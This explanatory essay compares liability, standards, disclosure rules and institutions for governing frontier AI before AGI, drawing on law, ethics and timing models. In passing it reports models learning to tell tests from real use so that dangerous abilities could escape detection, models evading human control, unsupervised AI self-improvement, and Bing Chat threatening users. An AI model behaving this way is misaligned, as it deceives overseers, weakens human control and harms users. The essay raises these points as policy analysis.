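# Liability, standards and institutions for governing AI before AGI arrives

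## What AGI governance means and which tools exist

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. AGI governance covers the laws, technical standards, company practices and public bodies that shape how companies build such systems, who may use them and who pays for the damage they cause. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, includes both existing and future systems in the field. The two are hard to separate in practice because most rules written with AGI in mind would first apply to today's models and the few companies that make them.

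Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar lower, at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten cognitive domains with tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 57%. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects the comparison with humans, arguing that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for "human-level" to define a single standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) keeps humans as the reference point but finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and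 lack robust comparisons with human performance. A statute that took effect "when AGI arrives" would therefore have no agreed trigger, and legislators would need to tie its duties to something they can measure.

Forecasts differ too. Shah and colleagues say they are highly uncertain but find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan notes that some leading researchers and executives expect AI agents to be more capable than any human in substantially all fields within the decade. He also allows, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, that progress could falter.

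### Frontier developers and their models in late 2026

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ramakrishnan names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, several of which work closely with cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. These developers build their products on foundation models, which they train on much of the text on the internet and then train further for particular kinds of work.

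By late 2026 these models could write software, assist with scientific research and carry out multi-step plans as agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, the best score rose in one year from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Several models met or passed human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had found thousands of serious security flaws across every major operating system and web browser.

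They were also doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents doing it, and how a company divides its computing power. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic had probably sped up its models' improvement on well-specified tasks about twofold. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

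### Why a developer may take too little care

A company has many selfish reasons to avoid accidents, including protecting its reputation, staff and property. The case for governance is that, even with these reasons, the company may take less care than the public would want.

*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) presents a basic model of how much care a company should take. Let *x* be what the company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimises the total, *x + p(x)h*. A company that pays for only part of *h* will minimise a different sum and spend too little. Suppose a $10 million testing programme would cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The programme would reduce expected harm by $50 million, so it is well worth buying. But if the developer would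 bear only a tenth of the loss, the programme would save it only $5 million, and a developer that considers only its own finances would decline.

The need for liability depends on who gets hurt. Shavell notes that customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the seller a reason to make it safer even without a lawsuit. A business choosing between two coding assistants can apply this pressure if it can tell which is safer. A town that loses electricity after an AI-assisted cyberattack can't, because it never bought anything from the developer.

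Competition adds to the problem. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a race to the bottom in which developers cut safety spending that brings no market advantage. It adds that with many developers, one may catch a fault that another has missed, and a mistake by any one of them is likely to be less catastrophic than a mistake by a dominant firm. Having fewer developers would therefore not necessarily be safer. Shah and colleagues, who work in the industry, also worry about racing, and want wider agreement on standards partly to prevent competitive pressure from eroding safety.

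By the end of 2026 developers were publicly discussing limits on their own pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that each lab adopt common limits on its models and not cross a limit until it had reached a given milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One proposed yardstick was pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before later training teaches it to write code or solve scientific problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own figures. Kaplan welcomed shared measures, saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit, and wrote that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. Because labs would make these commitments individually, a lab that kept to a limit could lose ground to one that refused. A binding rule would address this problem.

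Safety research has a similar problem. If a developer spends a year learning how to detect deception in its models and publishes the method, its rivals get it for free. If it keeps the method secret, other companies may repeat errors it has learned to avoid. Either way, the developer gets only part of the value of the research, so it has less reason to do it. The redactions in METR's assessment show a related conflict, since evidence that would help the public judge a risk can also help a competitor build a stronger model.

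Useful models benefit many people who never pay the developer. If a company had to pay for every harm its models caused, including harm to people it never dealt with, but collected only a fraction of the benefits, it could be discouraged from doing valuable work. Ramakrishnan gives this as one reason to prefer a liability rule based on whether the developer behaved reasonably.

### The tools, before harm and after it

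Liability is the oldest available tool and the one that needs no new statute. A person who suffers harm sues, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. A negligence rule requires the developer to pay only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability requires it to pay for the harm it caused even if it was careful. By 2026, American courts had begun to hear suits over foundation models, including claims that chatbots had contributed to users' suicides.

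Insurance builds on liability. A developer pays a premium and the insurer covers some of the damages, which gives the insurer a reason to ask for precautions or charge a careless customer more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses that insurers regulate mainly through cover for harm to third parties, so they can regulate only about as far as the law makes their customers liable.

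A technical standard is a published specification of how to do or test something, such as how to check whether a model can help an attacker break into a computer network. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law makes it mandatory. Disclosure rules require developers to tell a regulator or the public about their tests, safety practices or accidents, and sometimes to let an outside evaluator check. Licensing, as an article in Lawfare describes it, would require a company to get official permission before certain activities, such as developing or deploying a system especially likely to threaten national security.

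These tools need oversight bodies to write the requirements, read the disclosures, inspect companies and punish breaches. Some of these bodies are government agencies and others are private evaluators, and proposed international institutions would extend the work across borders. Curl and Rozenshtein note that an agency needs legal authority, technical expertise and a budget, and that some duties are much easier to check than others. An inspector can readily confirm that a company submitted a model for review, but will find it harder to establish whether the company's daily practice matches its public promises.

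Lawyers sort such tools by when the duty applies. Rules that apply before harm (*ex ante*), such as licensing, compulsory testing and most disclosure duties, bind a developer whether or not anyone is injured. Rules that apply after harm (*ex post*), of which liability is the main example, require payment once someone is injured. The categories overlap because the prospect of paying damages can change what a company does beforehand, and an insurer that covers accidents may require safeguards in advance. A voluntary standard imposes no duty by itself, but a regulator can make it compulsory and a court can use it to judge whether a developer took reasonable care.

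The case for imposing rules before harm occurs is stronger where damage is irreversible or happens too fast for a court to help. Curl and Rozenshtein give the examples of election interference, whose effect on voters cannot be undone, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. But a regulator has to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, it may predict badly and forbid too much. Imposing rules after harm occurs lets society learn from what actually goes wrong, but people get hurt while it learns.

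The two approaches also differ in who pays first. When rules apply before harm occurs, developers pay to comply and usually pass the cost on to customers. When the law applies only after an injury, the victim bears the loss and must then find a lawyer. A loss spread thinly over thousands of people may never reach a court because no single claim is worth bringing. Curl and Rozenshtein expect that an effective regime will need some of both approaches.

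### Shavell's four criteria

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) offers a more systematic way to choose between liability and regulation. It compares them on four points: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to administer.

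When a company knows more about its risks than the government does, liability has an advantage over detailed government rules, because it lets the company choose its precautions and makes it pay for bad choices. Frontier developers know far more about their models than regulators or judges do, and Ramakrishnan adds that even academic specialists lag well behind. The advantage is smaller under negligence, because a court must decide how much care was reasonable without the developer's knowledge. Strict liability spares the court that question. Under either form, Ramakrishnan warns, fear of lawsuits can discourage a developer from investigating its own risks or disclosing what it finds. This is a serious drawback for dangers that nobody yet understands well, such as a model evading human control.

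Regulation has an advantage over liability when a company could not pay for the harm it causes. A company can lose no more than it has, so the threat of damages deters less effectively when the potential harm exceeds its assets. A frontier developer could probably compensate the victims of an ordinary accident, but it could not compensate a country for a pandemic. A duty to test for biological risks would work even if the developer could not afford that compensation.

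The chance of escaping suit varies by case. The developer is easy to find, and a chatbot's conversation with a known user may leave a record that a court can read. But if an anonymous attacker uses a model to plan a crime, the victim may never learn that a model was involved, or which one. Curl and Rozenshtein list foreign adversaries and harms with no single responsible party among the cases that ordinary enforcement struggles to reach. Here too regulation has the advantage, because it does not need a victim to trace the injury to its source.

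Administrative costs favor liability in some respects and regulation in others. Courts spend money on a risk only after it causes harm, while a regulator must also inspect companies in years when no harm occurs. But litigation is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Supervising the few frontier developers should be cheaper than supervising an industry with thousands of firms, but a regulator would have to compete with those developers to hire experts.

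Shavell concluded that liability suits the activities behind a typical civil suit, while serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints as well. A frontier developer can create both kinds of risk with one model. The model might give a user bad advice, which resembles the ordinary case, or help someone make a biological weapon, which is much closer to the hazards that governments already regulate. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, cited by Curl and Rozenshtein, considers liability the most suitable tool for regulating AI. Ramakrishnan defends negligence law at length but concludes that developers also need legal duties that apply before harm occurs, and independent checks on whether they meet them.

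Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, supports combining liability with regulation. In the model, using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack the information to set the right level of precaution, and some injurers avoid being sued or cannot pay damages. When companies also face liability, a regulator may set lower minimum requirements than it otherwise would and let the better-informed company decide how much further to go.

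## The moral case for building governance before AGI

Shavell compares liability and regulation to determine which prevents harm at the lowest cost. His comparison does not settle whether a company is entitled to create a grave danger at all, or what it owes the people it endangers before anything goes wrong. Philosophers have worked on both questions for decades, mostly with cars, factories and nuclear plants in mind. Applying their arguments to AGI takes extra steps, some of which are weak.

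### Imposing risk without consent

The argument from consent starts from the premise that people have a right not to be exposed to serious danger without their agreement or some other good justification. A developer that released a dangerous AGI would expose everyone to such danger, and almost nobody has agreed to that, so the developer would need another justification. If the developer should not be the only judge of that justification, an outside body must already exist to examine it before the exposure begins.

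The right in the first premise is hard to define. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm can still violate someone's rights. If every increase in risk counts, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. A cut-off such as one in a million looks arbitrary, because a tradition that condemns stealing a penny has no minimum size for a wrong. Requiring actual consent is no better, because it would give each resident a veto over everybody else's driving, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007).

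Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, treats the right not to be exposed to risk by others as a presumption that good enough reasons can override. He concludes that others may expose a person to risk only within an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Requiring only that total benefits exceed total risks would let a factory sicken its neighbours for the sake of customers elsewhere, while requiring every risk to benefit the person who bears it would stop nearly all traffic. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks. Two drivers may endanger each other because both get to drive, and someone who lives beside one factory may buy the goods of another. The system must also be equitable, because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous jobs to one class, leave that class barely better off than it would be outside society, and still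 claim that everyone gained.

Road traffic roughly meets this test. Drivers endanger one another to a similar degree, and licences, speed limits and compulsory insurance keep this exchange of risks tolerable. AGI development doesn't meet it yet, because the public imposes no comparable risk on developers and no institution ensures that each exposed person benefits overall. A developer could reply that almost everyone would gain from new medicines and cheaper goods, which may be true, but Hansson's rule requires the developer to justify the risk to each person individually. Whether each person gets a fair share of the gains depends on taxes, health systems and laws that the developer does not control.

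Another test comes from T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an action is right only if the person doing it could justify it to everyone else on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes a dispute among Scanlon's followers over whether people's objections should be based on their prospects beforehand or on what actually happens to them. In a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of death. The second gives every child better prospects, but about a thousand children will die, and if we judge by outcomes, each of them has a graver complaint than any child with a paralysed leg. Judging by prospects seems better here, but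 it would also support a rule that conscripted a few people at random for painful medical experiments. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risk they have to live under.

The deaths in an AGI catastrophe would happen together, unlike those in the vaccine case. But on either view, much depends on the alternatives. People could reasonably reject a principle that let developers risk everyone's lives if testing and outside inspection would lower the risk with only a modest burden. They would have a weaker case against a developer that refused to wait twenty years, because anyone who died in the meantime of a disease that AGI could have cured would have an equally grave complaint about the delay.

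A promise to compensate people afterwards does not settle whether it is acceptable to put them at risk. Nozick considered a system in which anyone may harm anyone else provided they compensate the victim in full. He objected that some injuries may be beyond compensation, that the injurer may be unable to pay, and that people would live in fear. Someone who hears that a stranger may break his arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if that happens, will spend the month anxious. If the stranger then leaves him alone, he gets no compensation for the anxiety.

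### Who gains and who carries the risk

Under Hansson's condition of fairness, people who carry a risk should get a fair share of the gains or of the control. The profits and power from AGI would go first to a few companies and the countries that host them, while a catastrophe could reach everyone. Building AGI without institutions that spread the gains or the control would therefore be unfair.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes checking for this by sorting people into three roles: those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide. One person can hold several roles, and some combinations are ethically suspect. A farmer in a country with no AI industry is exposed, may benefit eventually and decides nothing. The head of a frontier developer holds all three roles, but the fact that she too would die in a global catastrophe is not enough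 to make her a safe judge of the risk. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) suggests that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

It is still undecided how unequal the benefits of AGI will be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers who might get advice from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. That advice could reach only the leaders of AI companies, or influential groups within one country, or much of the world. The paper suggests steering development towards wide access, while withholding dangerous knowledge such as how to design bioweapons.

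Fairness can also favour speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour launching sooner. This is a serious challenge to the assumption that caution always protects the vulnerable, but it depends on treatments such as a cure for ageing reaching them. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading country and those who take part in a successful launch might benefit disproportionately, but leaves that problem aside. Even the fairness case for an early launch needs institutions to distribute the gains.

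### Irreversible harm and future people

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that inherited ethics was inadequate for modern technology. Older moral rules dealt mainly with neighbours and contemporaries, who could object and retaliate. A technology that can ruin the conditions of human life also affects people who do not exist yet and can do neither. Jonas modelled the duty to them on a parent's duty to an infant, which holds even though the infant gives nothing in return. He concluded that people must act in ways compatible with the continuation of genuine human life, and that they may risk their own lives but not the existence of humanity. Where a technology might end genuine human life, he thought people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one.

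Taken literally, the rule about forecasts gives no answer when every option carries a catastrophic forecast. Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence would remain exposed to other threats to human survival, some of which superintelligence could reduce. Jonas's rule would then count against building AGI and against forgoing it. It also gives little help with probabilities, since one can imagine a disastrous outcome for almost anything. (The precautionary principle, a related legal idea, has similar troubles.)

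Part of Jonas's conclusion can be defended on more modest grounds. Averages are a good guide to repeated risks. If seat belts cut expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 more people will live each year. Hansson points out that this reasoning does not apply to a nuclear war or a major ecological threat to human life, because no later run of good luck can balance the loss. A government can accept this point without always believing the worst forecast. The point is a reason to keep the ability to detect and reverse mistakes, and to be especially wary of steps that would remove it.

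In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) tries to strengthen the case for caution with evolutionary history. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens*, after about 300,000 years, already faces dangers of its own making. The comparison is poor evidence about AGI because it sets a whole lineage of crabs against a single species, and because little can be inferred from the survival of animals about machines that people design. Klotz concludes only that there is a duty of caution and does not argue for abandoning AI research.

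### Who would answer for the harm

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible only for what that person could foresee and control. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control. When that behavior hurts someone, nobody meets the conditions for blame. If a society should not allow a dangerous activity unless someone will answer for the harm, it has to decide who that is before it allows the activity.

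The responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias's argument suggests. A developer that cannot predict a particular output may still know that its model is unpredictable, and can then be held responsible for releasing it. Someone who keeps a tiger is responsible if it escapes, even if she could not have guessed which way it would run. The law can also require payment without blame, as it does under strict liability.

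The remaining problem is largely practical. One company may train a model, another adapt it, a third run it on its servers and a fourth put it to use, and after an accident each can blame the others. A rule that sets out in advance who must test the system, who must monitor it and who can switch it off makes it harder to shift blame, and carrying out those duties may prevent the accident. The rule also has to give people authority along with their duties, because otherwise a safety officer who signs every release can be blamed for one they had no power to stop.

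*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states, too, have an international obligation to regulate AI, based on the human right to life. This obligation would apply even to governments that host no frontier developer, because they still have people to protect. The same right also gives states a reason to use AI, and the article allows that AI might sometimes be a preferred way to advance human rights, so the obligation is not simply to avoid AI.

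### Who is entitled to decide

John Rawls held that people use political power legitimately only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. The argument from legitimacy extends this to AGI. A decision that would transform everyone's life needs some kind of public authority. Building AGI would be such a decision, and no public has given a handful of companies that authority.

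*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers whether a superintelligent AI could have the right to govern. The paper argues that making demonstrably better policy would not settle the question. The political theorist Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise, which may not be possible if a system is far beyond their understanding. Hélène Landemore instead defends democracy on the grounds that diverse groups who deliberate together can outperform individual experts. Both points apply to executives who know more about AI than their fellow citizens. Their knowledge is a reason to consult them, but it does not entitle them to decide for everyone.

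The argument's weak premise is that building AGI is a political decision. Inventors don't normally ask permission, and the public never voted on the printing press, so a defender of the argument has to say why AGI is different. They can point to the danger it poses to bystanders or to its effect on self-government. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2025) takes the second approach, arguing that a superintelligent system could be safe and do what its makers intended, yet leave citizens with little control over their common life. Lazar concludes that a company pursuing such a system without considering how the public could control it is already putting democratic freedom at risk.

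Even then, it is unclear which public should decide. A vote in the US Congress would represent about 4% of the people whom an AGI disaster could kill. Moving the decision from companies to governments can also concentrate power further. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the military, reducing democratic oversight and increasing the danger of an AI-assisted coup. Enforcing a worldwide halt could itself lead towards totalitarian rule. These dangers grow with the regulator's powers. Requiring companies to submit test results to an agency that answers to courts and elected officials takes far less surveillance than enforcing a global ban.

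### Whether anyone can see far enough ahead

All of these arguments assume that people can say something useful about AGI before it arrives. Critics doubt this, and Lazar takes the record of failed predictions seriously. Some writers expected AI-generated content to destroy democratic institutions on its own, and earlier ones expected the internet to trap everyone in an echo chamber. Lazar thinks they wrongly inferred a technology's effects from its design without considering the society that would use it. Other critics say that speculation about AGI repeats AI companies' marketing and draws attention away from current harm.

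Lazar replies that foresight has helped before. Researchers showed early on that machine-learning systems used to make decisions about people could discriminate against minorities. They developed remedies and campaigned against systems that nobody could fix, and the harm so far has been smaller than their findings might have led people to fear. This suggests that their efforts helped, though nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

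According to Lazar, anticipation is most useful when a technology is advancing fast, new research could reach the public quickly, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some influence over them. Lazar regards the speed of adoption as the contentious point, since important inventions have often taken years to spread. But many companies already run software that can receive a new model through an online update. By 2010, Facebook could turn a research advance into a feature for 700 million users within months.

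To avoid fantasy, Lazar confines the method to a "technological horizon", the range of futures that people can reasonably understand from existing AI and institutions. People using it can work out, for instance, that large platform companies are likely to gain power if AI agents become reliable, without predicting that agents will dominate commerce. They can then draft procedures to adapt once they know more. Lazar thinks even radically transformative AI lies within the horizon if it grows out of today's systems, comes from today's leading companies and arrives in a world much like the present one. Lazar accepts that if those assumptions are wrong, anticipatory work on it is neither feasible nor urgent. Detailed rules for AGI would then be guesswork, but legislators could still strengthen general capacities, such as the ability to inspect a system and respond to an emergency.

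### The moral cost of delay

Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence would also do harm, because the technology could prevent many of the 170,000 deaths that occur every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, assuming medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. The threshold is very sensitive to the assumed lifespan. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be about 33%.

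A fuller version lets safety research reduce the danger over time. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate now, *m₁* the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which research shrinks the risk. Waiting pays only while the probability of catastrophe is above

(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*).

Below that level of risk, another year of waiting loses more expected life to ordinary deaths than it saves through safer AI. With Bostrom's death rates, and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the cut-off is about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is about nine years. If it starts at 20%, the best wait is eight months, and at 5% it is best to launch immediately. Bostrom's later models add aversion to risk, which lengthens the wait. They also assume a burst of safety progress once researchers have the finished system to study. In these models, it is often best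 to pause for months or a few years at that stage, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The surgery comparison omits consent. A heart patient accepts the risk for himself, while a developer would impose it on everybody, including healthy people who would rather wait. Adding up life expectancies also ignores who bears the risk. Hansson describes a chemical plant with a gas leak, which one repairman can fix but with a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of death. Sending the repairman minimises expected deaths (0.9 rather than 10), yet a reasonable manager might refuse to expose one man to that much danger.

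Bostrom's calculation also leaves out future generations. He cites his earlier work showing that very long delays could be best if they made human extinction less likely and future lives counted. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic complained that it assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems and would still lend support to acceleration. Bostrom's preface to the post said that other important factors would affect the best timeline overall.

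Bostrom's argument is much stronger against a long pause than against preparation. In his models, safety tests improve the expected result, though he stresses that their value depends on decision-makers being willing and able to act on what they learn. A government that wanted to hold back a finished AGI for six months of testing would need inspectors, legal powers and agreed procedures before the six months began. Preparation can also do harm. Bostrom warns that badly designed rules can slow useful products and replace work on real dangers with paperwork, and people who miss out on those products may be worse off.

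A duty to pause or ban further requires that the pause would make AGI safer, that developers elsewhere would stop too, and that the benefit would exceed the harm to people who die waiting. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could fail. Work might move to secret projects or less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden advance in AI when it ended. A temporary halt might also become permanent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), regard disaster as almost certain, and on that assumption even a harmful and imperfect halt can be worth attempting. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would need much better evidence that a halt would work.

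## How much to build before the evidence is in

People who put the risk of disaster from AGI at 5% and people who think it almost certain will keep disagreeing as long as nobody can measure the risk. Governments can't wait for them to agree, because leaving AI alone is also a decision with consequences. So governments have to choose how much regulation and oversight to build now, knowing they may be wrong.

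Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a general form of this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, so many businesses and habits depend on it that change is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could easily have restricted cars, but few people foresaw what cars would do to its air and layout. By 1970 the effects were obvious, but many residents could not get to work without a car. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the early ignorance to new technologies changing form and to their effects appearing only after companies have built them into products and people use them widely.

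Collingridge recommended decisions that people can reverse, correct and adapt, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He also studied what makes mature technologies hard to change, including competition, scale and long lead times.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. The evidence is also hard to interpret. Performance in tests does not reliably predict what a model will do in use, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In 2025, several developers had no proof that their new models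 would help novices make biological weapons, but added safeguards because their tests could not rule it out.

Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a particular policy. Other writers have proposed waiting for stronger evidence, taking precautions first, passing rules that produce evidence, or building up government capacity while delaying burdensome rules.

### Waiting for stronger evidence

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They wanted researchers to classify the ways AI could cause harm and then measure its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing tools. If an attacker can find the same instructions with a search engine, stopping a chatbot from giving them adds little safety.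 They said governments would also need a catalogue of possible policies and a plan for when to use each.

This is a case for delaying commitment, but the co-authors also called for some early action, namely a registry, model testing and incident reporting. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the milestones are easy to agree with but too vague to use. Nobody has said what would count as completing them, so an opponent of regulation could always claim the work was unfinished.

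The best argument for waiting is the record of rules written too soon. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. They also think overregulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. Such mistakes last because legislatures rarely revisit a law soon after passing it.

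### Taking precautions first

The precautionary principle is, broadly, that governments should not fail to act on a serious danger just because it is unproven. Under the strictest version, anyone who wants to do something risky must first prove it safe. The EU endorses a milder version, in which officials weigh the drawbacks of regulating against the drawbacks of not regulating. Some scholars reserve the principle for catastrophes, arguing that even a small chance of an unlimited loss outweighs a large chance of a limited gain.

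Project Syndicate's *A Precautionary Approach to Artificial Intelligence* argues that policy cannot wait for science to catch up in a field where facts are uncertain, values conflict, stakes are high and time is short. It also points out that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is no harm. An article in Lawfare argues against demanding certainty, because a state that could never restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject would have to repeal many ordinary safety rules.

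Winter and Bullock reject the strictest form of precaution because every revolutionary technology carries some risk, and a ban can do more damage than the technology it forbids. They also doubt that the argument from catastrophe settles much, because the stakes may be unlimited on both sides, as with Jonas's rule. This is a good reply to someone who multiplies a tiny probability by an infinite loss, but a much weaker one to someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 10%, because that person's argument doesn't depend on the loss being infinite.

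Winter and Bullock rely on their own rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. But past successes are weak evidence about rare disasters. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions helped lead engineers to neglect warnings before the tenth.

The EU's version survives these objections because it requires so little. A government that weighs the downsides of acting against those of not acting still has to decide what to do when it can't estimate either.

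### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. If scientists know little about an ingredient, a government may have reason to postpone a ban, since it could turn out to be a mistake. That reason doesn't apply to requiring labels, which will help people find out whether a ban is warranted.

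The paper lists fifteen objectives for AI. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks, and developers would register their frontier systems with them. Developers would also have to document

- each system's intended uses and basic facts such as its scale
- their own risk assessments, and assessments by an outside party
- their plans for reducing risks to society
- what they learn from monitoring a system after release
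- their security measures, use of computing power and shutdown procedures.

Regulators would see these documents in full, and the public would see redacted copies. Courts could compare one developer's documents with those of its peers. The remaining objectives are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of serious incidents.

Legal requirements matter here because developers have reasons not to collect or publish evidence against themselves. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies against putting dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer may read the document to a jury. If the law requires companies to keep written records of dangers, they can no longer protect themselves by not having any.

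Casper and colleagues also draw on the history of tobacco and climate policy. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Industries facing regulation paid for research that cast doubt on the risks and then cited the doubt as a reason to wait. S. J. Green, who had been head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, where technology companies fund or employ many of the researchers. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they report, had seventeen authors, five of whom had company affiliations that the article did not list. A note added later acknowledged such affiliations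 without specifying them.

The precedents are a good reason to distrust an industry that asks for more proof while controlling most of the data, but they are a poor guide to how dangerous AGI is. Smokers were already falling ill in 1965, and doctors could compare them with people who didn't smoke, whereas nobody can yet study harm from AGI. The hole in the ozone layer is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led them to look. That history supports collecting evidence early more clearly than it supports restrictions.

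Process rules also impose a burden, but Casper and colleagues consider it light, partly because the leading developers have already promised to do much of the work. They answer the objection that disclosure would lead to heavier regulation by arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks governments to establish reporting by frontier developers that would give researchers better evidence. But risk assessments are of little use to an agency unless it has staff who can judge the quality of the tests.

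### Building capacity and deferring heavy rules

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate without yet regulating heavily. Their argument assumes that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, could plausibly arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. It also assumes that some government oversight will eventually be unavoidable, because the technology will have military as well as civilian uses, and that the institutions for that oversight will take years to build.

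They would have governments start with information. Companies would publish what they safely can and report more sensitive matters privately to an agency, and auditors would later check both. The plan also includes

- legal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even where no law has been broken
- secure ways for agencies, companies and allied governments to share what they learn
- rules that take effect only when a specified danger appears, and definitions that an agency can update
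- public funding for model testing
- better security against the theft of models
- higher pay and faster hiring for technical staff.

They would also have Congress wait to block state AI laws until it has decided what should replace them. Most of this overlaps with the fifteen objectives of Casper and colleagues. The largest difference is the emphasis on what happens inside government, especially hiring.

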